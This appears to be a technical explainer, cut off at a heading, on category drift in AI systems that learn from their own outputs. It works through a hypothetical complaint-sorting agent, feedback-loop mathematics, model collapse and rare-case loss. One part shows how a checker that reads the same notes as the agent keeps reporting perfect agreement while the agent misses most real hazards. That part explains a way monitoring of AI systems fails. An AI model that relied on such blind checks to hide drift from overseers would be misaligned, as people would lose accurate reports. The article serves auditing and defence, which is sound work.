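# Category drift in AI systems that take their own outputs as inputs

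## What a self-fed AI system is and how its categories can drift

Many AI systems now read text that they wrote earlier. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with some independence) keeps notes and works from them the next day. A search assistant retrieves help articles that it drafted last month. A classifier learns from labels that its predecessor assigned. Each is a self-fed loop, in which a system's outputs are among its later inputs. A round is one pass through the loop, from an output to the next output that depends on it.

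These systems often sort cases into categories, such as urgent and ordinary emails, or posts that break a rule and posts that don't. Over many rounds, the cases that a category covers can change even though nothing in the world has changed and nobody has decided to change the category, which is called category drift. It is hard to notice because the people who run the system mostly watch scores, and these are often calculated from data that the loop supplies.

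Category drift is older than AI. Researchers who observe behaviour call it observer drift, which Ellgring, commenting on an article by Rojahn, describes as a change over time in how observers apply the definitions of behavioural categories. In single-case research, according to *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, what looks like a treatment effect may instead come from a change in how observers code. A self-fed AI system has another source of drift, because its earlier decisions are part of the input for later ones.

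### Four routes back into the system

The most obvious way for an AI system to take in its own outputs is to read notes it wrote earlier. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and memory, extracts patterns and reorganises the memory. Operators can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams*, the process merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and writes the result to a new store, leaving the old one intact. This is sensible maintenance, but it also creates a loop, because the next session starts from memory that a model wrote partly from earlier memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies self-reinforcing error as the central risk of letting agents store their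 own reflections, since one wrong reflection in a long-running agent may influence thousands of decisions over several weeks.

Retrieved documents can feed a model's outputs back to it in a similar way, but indirectly. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using passages fetched from a collection, which it ordinarily only reads. Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, proposes adding good answers to the collection. Let $D_t$ be the collection at time $t$ and $q$ a question. The system retrieves passages $X = R(q, D_t)$ and generates an answer $y = G(q, X)$. If the answer passes an acceptance check, $W$ adds it to the collection, giving $D_{t+1} = W(D_t, y)$. Otherwise, $D_{t+1} = D_t$. An answer to one customer can then serve as evidence in the answer to the next. Chinthala also defines $\alpha(D_t)$, the fraction of the collection that a model generated, and treats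 it as a quantity to cap.

Outputs can also return as training data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a closed cycle in which a model gathers or generates data, selects from it, learns from the selection and refines its own answers. By their definition the cycle runs without continuing human annotation. Nobody has to build such a loop on purpose. As *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes, models draft text, people and ranking systems choose what to publish, and some of the published text later trains new models. (Repeated training on generated data can also cost a model diversity and accuracy, a failure known as model collapse.)

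The last way categories can drift is through the system's use of its own judgements as scores. One example is "outcomes", a feature in Anthropic's announcement. A developer writes a rubric, a separate grader scores the agent's work against it, and the agent tries again if the work falls short. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's reasoning does not influence it. But the grader and the agent may still draw on the same source. Spiral, a writing product that uses the feature, scores each draft against editorial principles and a description of the user's voice, both pulled from memory. If an operator also lets a model rewrite such a memory from past sessions, the scoring standard itself becomes an output of the system.

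### A complaint-sorting agent

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances and receives 1,000 complaints a week. An agent labels each one "safety complaint" (a report of a risk of injury) or "other". It keeps a page of notes on what counts as a safety complaint and rewrites the page every week based on the complaints it has just sorted. Every few months, the company trains the next version of the agent on the labels that the current version assigned. A round lasts a week for the notes and a few months for the labels. To check quality, a second model (the checker) labels the same complaints using the same page of notes, and a dashboard shows how often it agrees with the agent.

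Suppose that every week, 50 of the 1,000 complaints report a risk of injury. In 20 of them, somebody has been hurt. Another 20 describe an obvious danger that has not hurt anyone yet, and in the last 10 the reader has to infer the danger.

### The definition and the cases it covers

The first line of the notes defines a safety complaint as a report of a risk of injury, and nobody ever edits that line. Below are three complaints, one of each sort, with the labels the agent would give the same words at three different times.

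| Complaint | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle's handle came off and I scalded my hand." | safety | safety | safety |
| "The toaster's plug gets too hot to touch." | safety | safety | other |
| "My two-year-old can open the battery cover on your kitchen scale." | safety | other | other |

The change comes from the rest of the page. Each week the agent adds examples under the definition, and injuries make the clearest examples, so by week 6 the page lists burns, cuts and shocks. A loose battery cover resembles none of these, since the danger is that a child swallows the battery, and the agent files it under "other". Later rewrites therefore draw on safety complaints that include no such cases. The agent also adds a tip to look for harm to a person, and by week 12 it no longer labels the hot plug as a safety complaint either. Anyone who checked a single week's labels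 against that week's page would find them reasonable. The category could as easily have widened. If the agent had collected examples of alarmed wording, it might have started to include complaints from customers who don't feel safe giving the company a card number.

Let $f_t(x) = 1$ if the system at round $t$ labels complaint $x$ a safety complaint, and $0$ otherwise. The category then covers the set $E_t = \{x : f_t(x) = 1\}$. The function $f_t$ depends on the written definition, the rest of the notes, any retrieved documents and the model's trained parameters, so it can change even when the definition stays the same. An audit that compares only the wording of the definition in week 1 and week 12 will miss such a change.

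Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the same separation in training where a rubric supplies the reward. They argue that a criterion's meaning can shift while its text stays the same, because the answers being assessed change, the model learns to satisfy the criterion's wording in ways that violate its intent, or the evaluator changes when developers retrain it. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. A shift in meaning also does not always indicate a loop. An AI judge is often a third-party service, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a new version or a changed prompt can alter its scoring without notice.

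### Which distribution shifts a loop can cause

Machine learning has standard names for the ways data can change, and these help classify category drift. Here $x$ is an input, the text of a complaint, and $y$ is its label. The joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift in which one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

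In covariate shift, the inputs change, so $p(x)$ moves while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For the company, the cause might be a new product line that brings complaints about parts no earlier customer mentioned. In prior probability shift, or label shift, the class frequencies change, so $p(y)$ moves while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. This happens when safety complaints double but the mix of complaints within that category doesn't change. In concept shift, the same complaints arrive, so $p(x)$ stays the same, but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, changes.

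Whether a loop can produce these by itself depends on whose label $y$ is. If $y$ is the label that the company's safety staff would give after careful thought, rewriting the notes changes none of the three for incoming complaints, because the notes don't affect how dangerous the kettles are or what customers write. If $y$ is the label that the agent records, the loop can cause concept shift by itself, as in the table above.

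The recorded frequencies then change. The agent records 50 safety complaints in week 1, 40 in week 6 and 20 in week 12, so the recorded rate falls from 5% to 2%. A manager who sees only the rate may conclude that the products have become safer. The loop can also change inputs, but only in the data that the system stores and learns from. If the company trains the next version only on complaints that the agent labelled with high confidence, and the agent labelled those about battery covers with low confidence, complaints about battery covers disappear from the training set.

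Shifts in the incoming complaints depend on people's behavior. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes external shifts, which would have happened without the model, from internal shifts, which follow from decisions based on its predictions. For instance, a system that ranks patients by urgency may alter which patients arrive. Similarly, if the company phoned customers who made safety complaints and sent everyone else a form letter, customers might learn to mention burns. The paper also describes a loop that doesn't require people to react, in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions made from its earlier predictions. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) treats concept drift that a system induces in its own data as one of several effects of such hidden loops, along with the amplification of errors.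 These effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time, and even then they may not show up in the validation scores if the validation data are part of the loop.

### Goodhart's law, and a proxy that moves

The general problem with scores is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate measure to guide them. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia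 lists Goodhart's conference paper as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later account by Goodhart that a central-banking blog reposted, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law is therefore an adage and can't be used to predict how fast or in which direction a measure will fail.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, "Improving ratings", is about the auditing of British universities.

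Strathern's "target" is a number that somebody has to hit. In work on AI systems it is more useful to keep the word for what lies behind the number. The target is what the people responsible mean the category to pick out, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in on which they score, filter or train the system. For the central banks, low inflation was the target and the money supply the proxy. For the company, the target is reports of a risk of injury, and the proxy is the agreement rate on the dashboard. (Later writers distinguish four variants of the law by how proxy and target come apart.)

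The central banks could see that their proxy had failed because statisticians collected inflation figures from shop prices, independently of the money supply. The company has no such independent measure for its complaint agent. Its dashboard shows the probability that the agent and checker agree, $P(f_t(x) = g_t(x))$, where $g_t$ is the checker's labelling, and both models work from the same page. For simplicity, suppose that they apply the page identically and never mistake an ordinary complaint for a safety complaint.

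| | Week 1 | Week 6 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints labelled "safety" | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Agreement between agent and checker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the target | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Share of real safety complaints caught | 100% | 80% | 40% |

By week 12 the agent misses 30 of the 50 complaints that matter, but the figures on the dashboard have not changed. Agreement with the target is still 97%, because the other 950 of the 1,000 complaints were always clear cases.

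In the ordinary version of Goodhart's problem, the measure stays fixed while behaviour shifts towards it, usually because someone gains by hitting the number. A self-fed loop can go wrong without that incentive, because the company recomputes its proxy each week from a page the agent has just rewritten. The agent and the proxy therefore adjust to each other, and a score that measures the distance between them can stay perfect however far both have moved from the target. The same problem can arise in retraining. If the company trains the next version on the labels from week 12 and tests it on a held-out portion of those labels, the new version can score 100% and still miss the hot plugs.

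Checks on new entries are also vulnerable to this problem. In Chinthala's acceptance check, a language model estimates how strongly the retrieved passages support each sentence of an answer, and the average must reach 0.65. Those passages come from $D_t$, which already contains earlier accepted answers. Once the collection includes an article with a narrowed account of safety complaints, a later answer that repeats the narrowing counts as well grounded. Another test rejects near-duplicates, but a reworded repetition can pass it. Chinthala lists the collection's long-term drift among the unexplored questions.

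Replacing the checker with a person helps less if that person learns the category from the agent's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers who graded model outputs kept revising their criteria to fit the outputs they saw. The paper calls this criteria drift, and its authors doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. Some of this is ordinary learning, since people often find out what they mean by a category only when they see cases. But a reviewer at the company who has spent three months reading complaints under the agent's labels may come to think that a safety complaint must involve an injury, and would then honestly label the hot plug complaint "other".

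## Measuring how strongly a system feeds on its own outputs

The company's dashboard stayed at 100% because the agent and the checker read the same page of notes. Anyone who had drawn a map of the system could have seen this on the first day. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a suitable map, the block diagram, from the study of dynamical systems. Each box is a process, and each arrow shows data passing from one process to another. The system is a closed loop if an arrow runs from an output back to an earlier box, and an open loop otherwise.

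For an audit, a table serves the same purpose and has more room for detail. It needs one row for each later use of an output.

| Output | Storage | What reads it later | What filters it | Independent data that enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's labels | Complaint database | The weekly rewrite of the notes | The agent's choice of clear examples | Text of new complaints |
| Agent's labels | Complaint database | Training of the next version | Nothing, unless the company drops doubtful labels | Text of complaints, but no labels |
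| Page of notes | Agent's memory | The agent and the checker, a week later | Nothing | The definition in the first line |
| Checker's labels | Dashboard | The manager | Nothing | None |

The last column matters most. Every week customers send text that the agent did not write, but nobody outside the loop ever labels it.

According to Pagan and colleagues, retraining closes a feedback loop only if the model's decisions affect which data it later learns from. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lent to them. Suppose the company asked its safety staff to label complaints for the next training run. If they labelled a random sample, training would no longer depend on the agent's decisions. If they labelled only the complaints that the agent had flagged, the loop would stay closed even though people wrote every label, because staff would never see a battery-cover complaint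 that the agent had filed under "other".

Some loops form because a system's outputs change how people outside it behave. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using it, so it receives even less of their speech. A customer who warned about a hot plug and got a form letter may also stop writing, in which case even the text in the last column depends partly on the agent.

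### When retraining settles

A map of a feedback loop doesn't show how strong the loop is. The usual starting point for measuring strength is the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed this theory. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

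Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that arise once the model is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on case $z$. The loop has settled when retraining returns the parameters it started from.

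Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens if the model's influence on the data is small enough. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $L$ describes how fast its slope changes as the data or the parameters change. (They write $\beta$ for $L$, but $\beta$ will mean feedback strength below.) Each round multiplies the distance to the settled model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, so the loop settles if $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$. At or above that limit, retraining can fail to settle. They also give an example in which the data jump abruptly and no settled model exists. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

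A settled model fits the data it helps to produce, but it can still be wrong. If the complaint agent's notes stopped changing in week 12, the loop would have settled with the hot-plug complaints still filed under "other".

Data from outside the loop make settling easier. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a share $a$ of each round's data come from a source that the model does not affect, which changes the factor to $(1-a)\,\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If the factor was 1.5 without outside data, a share of more than one third brings it below 1. But the outside source has to stay fixed. In a simulation based on credit records, they compared a fixed outside population with one that shifted at random every round. A larger outside share reduced the retrained model's losses relative to the settled models when the population was fixed, and increased them when it shifted.

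### Hardt's stable-signal model

In the complaint agent, the model has a large influence because it supplies every label. Hardt (2026) studies what retraining does when influence is strong in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. One of Hardt's examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the promising ones prominently. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, which the platform doesn't control, and partly on the platform's prediction.

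To apply this to complaints, let $h_t(x)$ be a score that version $t$ of the agent gives complaint $x$, and let the agent label $x$ a safety complaint when the score reaches a cut-off $c$. Let $s(x)$ be the stable signal, the part of the evidence about $x$ that no earlier version influenced. The value $Y$ that the company records for training is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \alpha\, s(x) + \beta\, h_t(x).$$

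Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ the feedback strength. The company trains the next version to minimise the average of $(h(x)-Y)^2 + \delta\, h(x)^2$, where $\delta \ge 0$ sets a penalty on large scores, a common form of regularisation. Because the score of each complaint can be chosen separately, the minimum follows from setting the derivative to zero for one complaint at a time:

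$$2\big(h(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\big) + 2\delta\, h(x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_{t+1}(x) = \frac{\alpha\, s(x) + \beta\, h_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

The mix of complaints can therefore change from round to round without affecting the result, as long as no kind of complaint disappears.

At a fixed point, $h_{t+1} = h_t = h^*$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$h^* = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, s, \qquad h_t - h^* = \left(\frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\right)^{t} (h_0 - h^*).$$

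The loop converges from every starting point exactly when $|\beta| < 1+\delta$.

Suppose first that $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0$, so that the current version has nine times the weight of the signal. The fixed point is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ times the signal, and each round leaves 90% of the error, so about 12% ($0.9^{20}$) remains after 20 rounds. The signal therefore eventually determines the score completely, even though its weight is only one tenth. Twenty rounds take 20 weeks for the notes, but five years for a model that the company retrains every three months.

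If $\beta$ rises to 1.1, the error grows by 10% a round and is nearly seven times as large after 20 rounds. A penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ lowers the factor to $1.1/1.5$, about 0.73. The loop then converges again, but to $0.1/(1.5-1.1)$, a quarter of the signal's size.

Feedback can also be negative. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict which patients will be readmitted. A high predicted risk prompts extra care, the care prevents the readmission, and the recorded outcome does not match the prediction. With $\beta = -0.9$, the scores alternate above and below the fixed point as they approach it.

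### Why rankings last longer than cut-offs

In all the convergent cases so far, the loop recovers the signal's direction but not necessarily its size. Complaints keep their order, but every score can shrink or grow by the same factor. This is harmless if staff read complaints in order of score, but it is a serious problem for a category with a fixed cut-off, as in the table below, where $\alpha = 0.1$ and the cut-off is 0.5.

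| Complaint | Signal | β 0.9, δ 0 | β 0.8, δ 0 | β 0.95, δ 0 | β 1.1, δ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalded hand | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 0.23 |
| Hot plug | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| Battery cover | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Noisy blender | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Number labelled "safety" | | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The complaints are the same in every column. Lowering the feedback strength from 0.9 to 0.8 empties the category, even though the change might seem like an improvement. An operator who changes anything in the loop should therefore set the cut-off again, using cases whose labels come from outside the loop.

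The company could instead label the 50 highest-scoring complaints every week. Only the order of the scores would then matter, but the count would stay at 50 even if a dangerous product doubled the real number. Hardt's alternative is to rescale all the scores to a standard overall size after each round. If the operator measures that size on the same fixed set of complaints each time, a cut-off on the rescaled scores keeps its meaning once the loop has converged. Rescaling works for any positive $\beta$ unless the loop starts exactly opposite to the signal. Each round, a measure of the angle between scores and signal is multiplied by at most $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is 0.92 for $\beta = 1.1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 10$, so strong feedback slows convergence but doesn't prevent it.

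Even the order is guaranteed to be preserved only if feedback is equally strong for every kind of complaint. Hardt also treats the case where feedback varies, which has the fixed point $\alpha s(x)/(1+\delta-\beta(x))$. If $\beta$ is 0.8 for hot plugs and 0.9 for battery covers, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty, hot plugs settle at 0.35 and battery covers at 0.55, although hot plugs have the higher signal. Uneven feedback is likely in the complaint agent because its notes list some hazards and omit others.

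### Estimating feedback strength

In Hardt's model, an operator can calculate $\beta$ from three successive versions. Each version scores the same fixed set of complaints, and then

$$b = \frac{\langle h_{t+2}-h_{t+1},\; h_{t+1}-h_t \rangle}{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t \rVert^2}, \qquad \beta = (1+\delta)\,b, \qquad \alpha s = (1+\delta)(h_{t+1} - b\,h_t).$$

For the numerator, multiply the two changes in each complaint's score and average over complaints. The denominator is the average squared first change.

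Suppose $\delta = 0$ and three successive versions score the hot plug 0.300, 0.340 and 0.376, and the battery cover 0.150, 0.190 and 0.226. Both scores rise by 0.040 and then by 0.036, so $\beta = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9$. The stable part is $0.340 - 0.9 \times 0.300 = 0.07$ for the plug and 0.055 for the cover. Dividing by $1-\beta$ gives the scores they will settle at, 0.70 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, both complaints are "other" in all three versions, but the calculation predicts that both will become safety complaints.

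Noise easily swamps small changes in scores. Suppose each recorded score in this example has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The error in the middle version's score enters the two changes with opposite signs, which lowers the numerator, and the errors in the first two versions' scores increase the denominator. The formula would then give about 0.43 instead of 0.9, even with a very large set of complaints. Averaging several scoring runs per version reduces this bias.

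The formula also fails if the signal or the feedback strength changes between rounds. If a new product raises the stable part of both scores by 0.01 before the third version, for example, the second change becomes 0.046 instead of 0.036. The formula then gives 1.15, which makes a converging loop look like a diverging one.

A randomised test avoids this confusion. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it, then check whether the next predictions correlate with this noise. Only feedback can cause such a correlation, since the noise is unrelated to anything else. The slope of the next predictions on the noise estimates $\beta$, with a standard error of about $\sigma/(\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the natural spread of the next predictions, $\sigma_\nu$ the spread of the noise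 and $n$ the number of cases. With 1,000 complaints, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma_\nu = 0.1$, the standard error is 0.095, too large to distinguish a $\beta$ of 0.9 from 1.0. Adjusting for each case's current prediction reduces the error by explaining part of the natural spread. If the remaining spread is 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.03.

Wager and colleagues tried this on logs from a search engine's classifier, to which they had added artificial feedback, and recovered the feedback's approximate shape. Their method doesn't require a map of the channels, so it can reveal one that the auditor missed. It assumes that noise added to one case affects the later prediction for that same case. But the complaint agent's notes apply a decision about one battery cover to all of them, so independent nudges up and down would largely cancel. Giving each group of similar complaints the same nudge would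 work better. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that more noise improves the measurement but makes the predictions worse, so for safety complaints the company should run the test on a copy of the system.

### How much fresh data a training loop needs

For a language model, Hardt replaces scores with probabilities. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next word in good independent data, and $P_t$ the distribution that the model produces in round $t$. If a share $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the current model and the rest is fresh, a model that fits its training data exactly obeys

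$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t, \qquad P_t - P^* = \lambda^t (P_0 - P^*).$$

With 95% self-generated data, the error falls to a tenth in about 45 rounds, because $0.95^{45} \approx 0.10$. The error still shrinks toward zero if the fresh share decreases over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, which leaves about 29% of the original error permanently.

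Many operators keep old data instead of replacing them. Let the pool start with $n_0$ items and gain $r$ fresh and $g$ generated ones per round. After round $t$, the pool holds $N_{t+1} = n_0 + (t+1)(r+g)$ items, and

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \left(1 - \frac{r}{N_{t+1}}\right)(P_t - P^*).$$

As the pool grows, each fresh batch becomes a smaller part of it, so over many rounds the error shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$. If a tenth of each addition is fresh, the error shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, and halving it takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many rounds. The error at round 100 would be half as large at about round 100,000.

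| Fresh share per round | Rounds to halve the error, replacing data | Multiple of elapsed rounds to halve it, keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | about 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 7 | about 1,000 |
| 25% | 3 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

This slowness matters when the pool starts with wrong labels, as it would if the company began collecting in week 12. A pool that starts with correct labels has no error to remove, and keeping it has other advantages when data are finite, so researchers disagree about whether to replace old data or accumulate it.

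*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that training on older snapshots as well as the latest one can speed up convergence. The sign of the feedback helps to reconcile this with Hardt's result. If each new version in Hardt's model learns equally from the last two rounds and $\beta = -0.9$, the error is multiplied by about 0.67 each round instead of 0.9, because averaging damps the swings. With $\beta = 0.9$, the factor rises to 0.93. A self-confirming loop, like the complaint agent's, therefore corrects itself more slowly if it keeps learning from old outputs.

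### What the formulas assume

Hardt's results describe training sets so large that chance has no effect. Under that assumption, a model trained entirely on its own outputs would never change, because $\lambda = 1$ gives $P_{t+1} = P_t$. The complaint agent does change, partly because it picks clear examples for its notes. Finite data also cause change and can remove rare cases altogether.

They also alter how much weight fresh data should get. Consider a model that estimates a single average, and let each round supply equal numbers of fresh and generated cases. Let $v$ be the random error (as a variance) in the average of one batch, $V$ the error of the model once the loop has settled, and $w$ the weight on the fresh batch. Generated cases carry over the previous model's error and add sampling error of their own, so

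$$V = w^2 v + (1-w)^2 (V + v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{V}{v} = \frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}.$$

The minimum lies where $w^2 + w = 1$, at $w \approx 0.62$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives this weight for equal amounts of real and generated data, and *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds it again for a method that fits its training data exactly. In all the settings the second paper studies, the best weight on real data is at least one half. The exact weight is not critical, since $V/v$ is 0.62 at the optimum and 0.67 at equal weights. At a weight of 0.1, however, $V/v$ is 4.3, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the fresh batch. A weight of 0.1 on fresh data, which is plenty in the infinite case, can therefore be a poor choice in practice.

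Generated data with a systematic error may deserve no weight, because the error does not average out. In the regression setting of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), simply mixing generated data with real data did not prevent collapse, and the best strategy was to discard almost all of the generated data.

A real model also can't reproduce its training distribution perfectly. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) allowed for this, but its proof of stability covered generated shares only up to about a third. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) extended the proof to larger shares. Let $k$ be the number of generated items per real item, and $m$ a measure of how badly the best available model misfits the data. If $m < 1$ and $k < 1/(2m)$, a loop that starts close enough to the best model approaches it with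 a guaranteed factor per round of

$$\frac{k(1+m)}{1+k(1-m)}.$$

For a perfect fit, $m = 0$ and the factor is $k/(1+k)$, which is Hardt's $\lambda$. With 95% generated data, $k = 19$. A misfit of $m = 0.02$ raises the factor from 0.95 to 0.988, and the number of rounds guaranteed to cut the error to a tenth rises from 45 to about 187. At $m = 0.03$, the theorem no longer applies when 95% of the data is generated.

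Sampling temperature also matters. Operators often set it below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature in its equations. For a category that makes up 5% of the real data, with a temperature of 0.5 and a tenth of the data fresh each round, solving the paper's equilibrium equation for two classes gives a settled share of about 0.5%. With half the data fresh, the share is still only 2.5%. The fresh data keep the category from vanishing, but its share settles below the true 5%.

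Marchi and colleagues also prove how much human data is enough to guarantee convergence to within a certain distance of the equilibrium. The amount depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is 1% and the temperature is 1, their condition requires more than 20,000 human items per generated one. But at that temperature and with exact training, their equation converges for any positive share of human data, so the amount in the theorem is sufficient but not necessary.

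More fresh data can't help if the data aren't independent of the model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which a model's outputs shape users' preferences, which then determine which outputs the next model learns from. The company's reviewer, who has come to think that a safety complaint must involve an injury, is in the same position as these users. If the reviewer's labels enter training as "fresh" data, part of what the operator counts as $\alpha$ is $\beta$.

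Hardt's $s(x)$ is whatever the earlier outputs did not influence, so it can include things other than the real danger the company wants to measure. If the underlying language model has always reacted to alarmed wording, that reaction is also part of $s(x)$, and retraining will converge on the mixture. The company cannot detect this from even a precise estimate of $\beta$, so it has to compare the recovered signal with judgements from its safety staff.

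Finally, every kind of case has to stay in the data, and a category's total can hold steady even when some kinds are disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random changes to the generated images had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made typical bags less typical. The complaint agent instead loses borderline cases first, starting with the battery covers, but newly added complaints could hide those losses too. If 30 complaints in alarmed wording replaced the 30 real hazards missing in week 12,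 the weekly count would be back at 50. To notice the replacement, the company would have to count injuries, obvious dangers and inferred dangers separately, using labels that the agent did not assign.

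## Estimating how fast rare cases disappear

The complaint agent loses battery-cover complaints partly because it is biased towards clear examples, but a loop can also lose rare cases through neutral drift, which is change that comes from finite sampling alone. Suppose the company has each version of the agent write 200 safety complaints and trains the next version only on those, to keep customers' details out of the training data. Suppose also that each version reproduces the mix of hazards it learned from, without bias. The number of battery-cover complaints in a batch then depends on chance, and if a batch contains none, the next version never learns to write one.

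### The chance of losing a hazard

Let $p$ be a hazard's share of what the current version writes. One complaint misses the hazard with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $M$ complaints in a batch miss it is

$$P(\text{missing}) = (1-p)^M.$$

With $M = 200$ complaints per batch, a hazard with a 1% share is missing from about 13% of batches ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$), and one with a 0.1% share is missing from about 82%. A batch must contain about $3/p$ complaints to keep the chance of losing a hazard with share $p$ below 5% in a single round, which is 300 complaints for a 1% share and 3,000 for a 0.1% share.

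These risks accumulate over rounds. Each new complaint in effect copies its hazard from a random complaint in the previous batch, and many complaints are never copied. By round 10, all 200 complaints trace back to about 35 in the first batch, so the chance that a hazard has disappeared is about $(1-p)^{35}$.

| Hazard's share | Expected number in 200 | Missing from the first batch | Gone by round 5 | Gone by round 10 |
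|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 53% | 70% |
| 2% | 4 | 2% | 28% | 50% |
| 5% | 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

Biologists know this process as Wright–Fisher drift, in which gene variants spread or die out by chance in a finite population. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* applies it to text and also covers loops that replace only part of their data. Let $\mu_t$ be the hazard's share of the pool, and let a batch of $M$ generated complaints replace a fraction $\varphi$ of that pool. If $K$ of them mention the hazard, then

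$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\varphi)\mu_t + \varphi\,\frac{K}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t] = \mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t) = \frac{\varphi^2\,\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}.$$

The expected share never changes, but the actual share varies randomly. For a hazard at 1%, replacing all 200 complaints moves the share by about 0.70 percentage points (one standard deviation). Replacing only 50 moves it by 0.35 points, so the variance is a quarter as large. But four such rounds replace as many complaints as one full round and accumulate about as much variance. Partial replacement mainly slows the drift, because if the hazard is missing from a batch of 50, its share falls from 1% to 0.75% rather than to zero.

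### How "safety complaint" narrows

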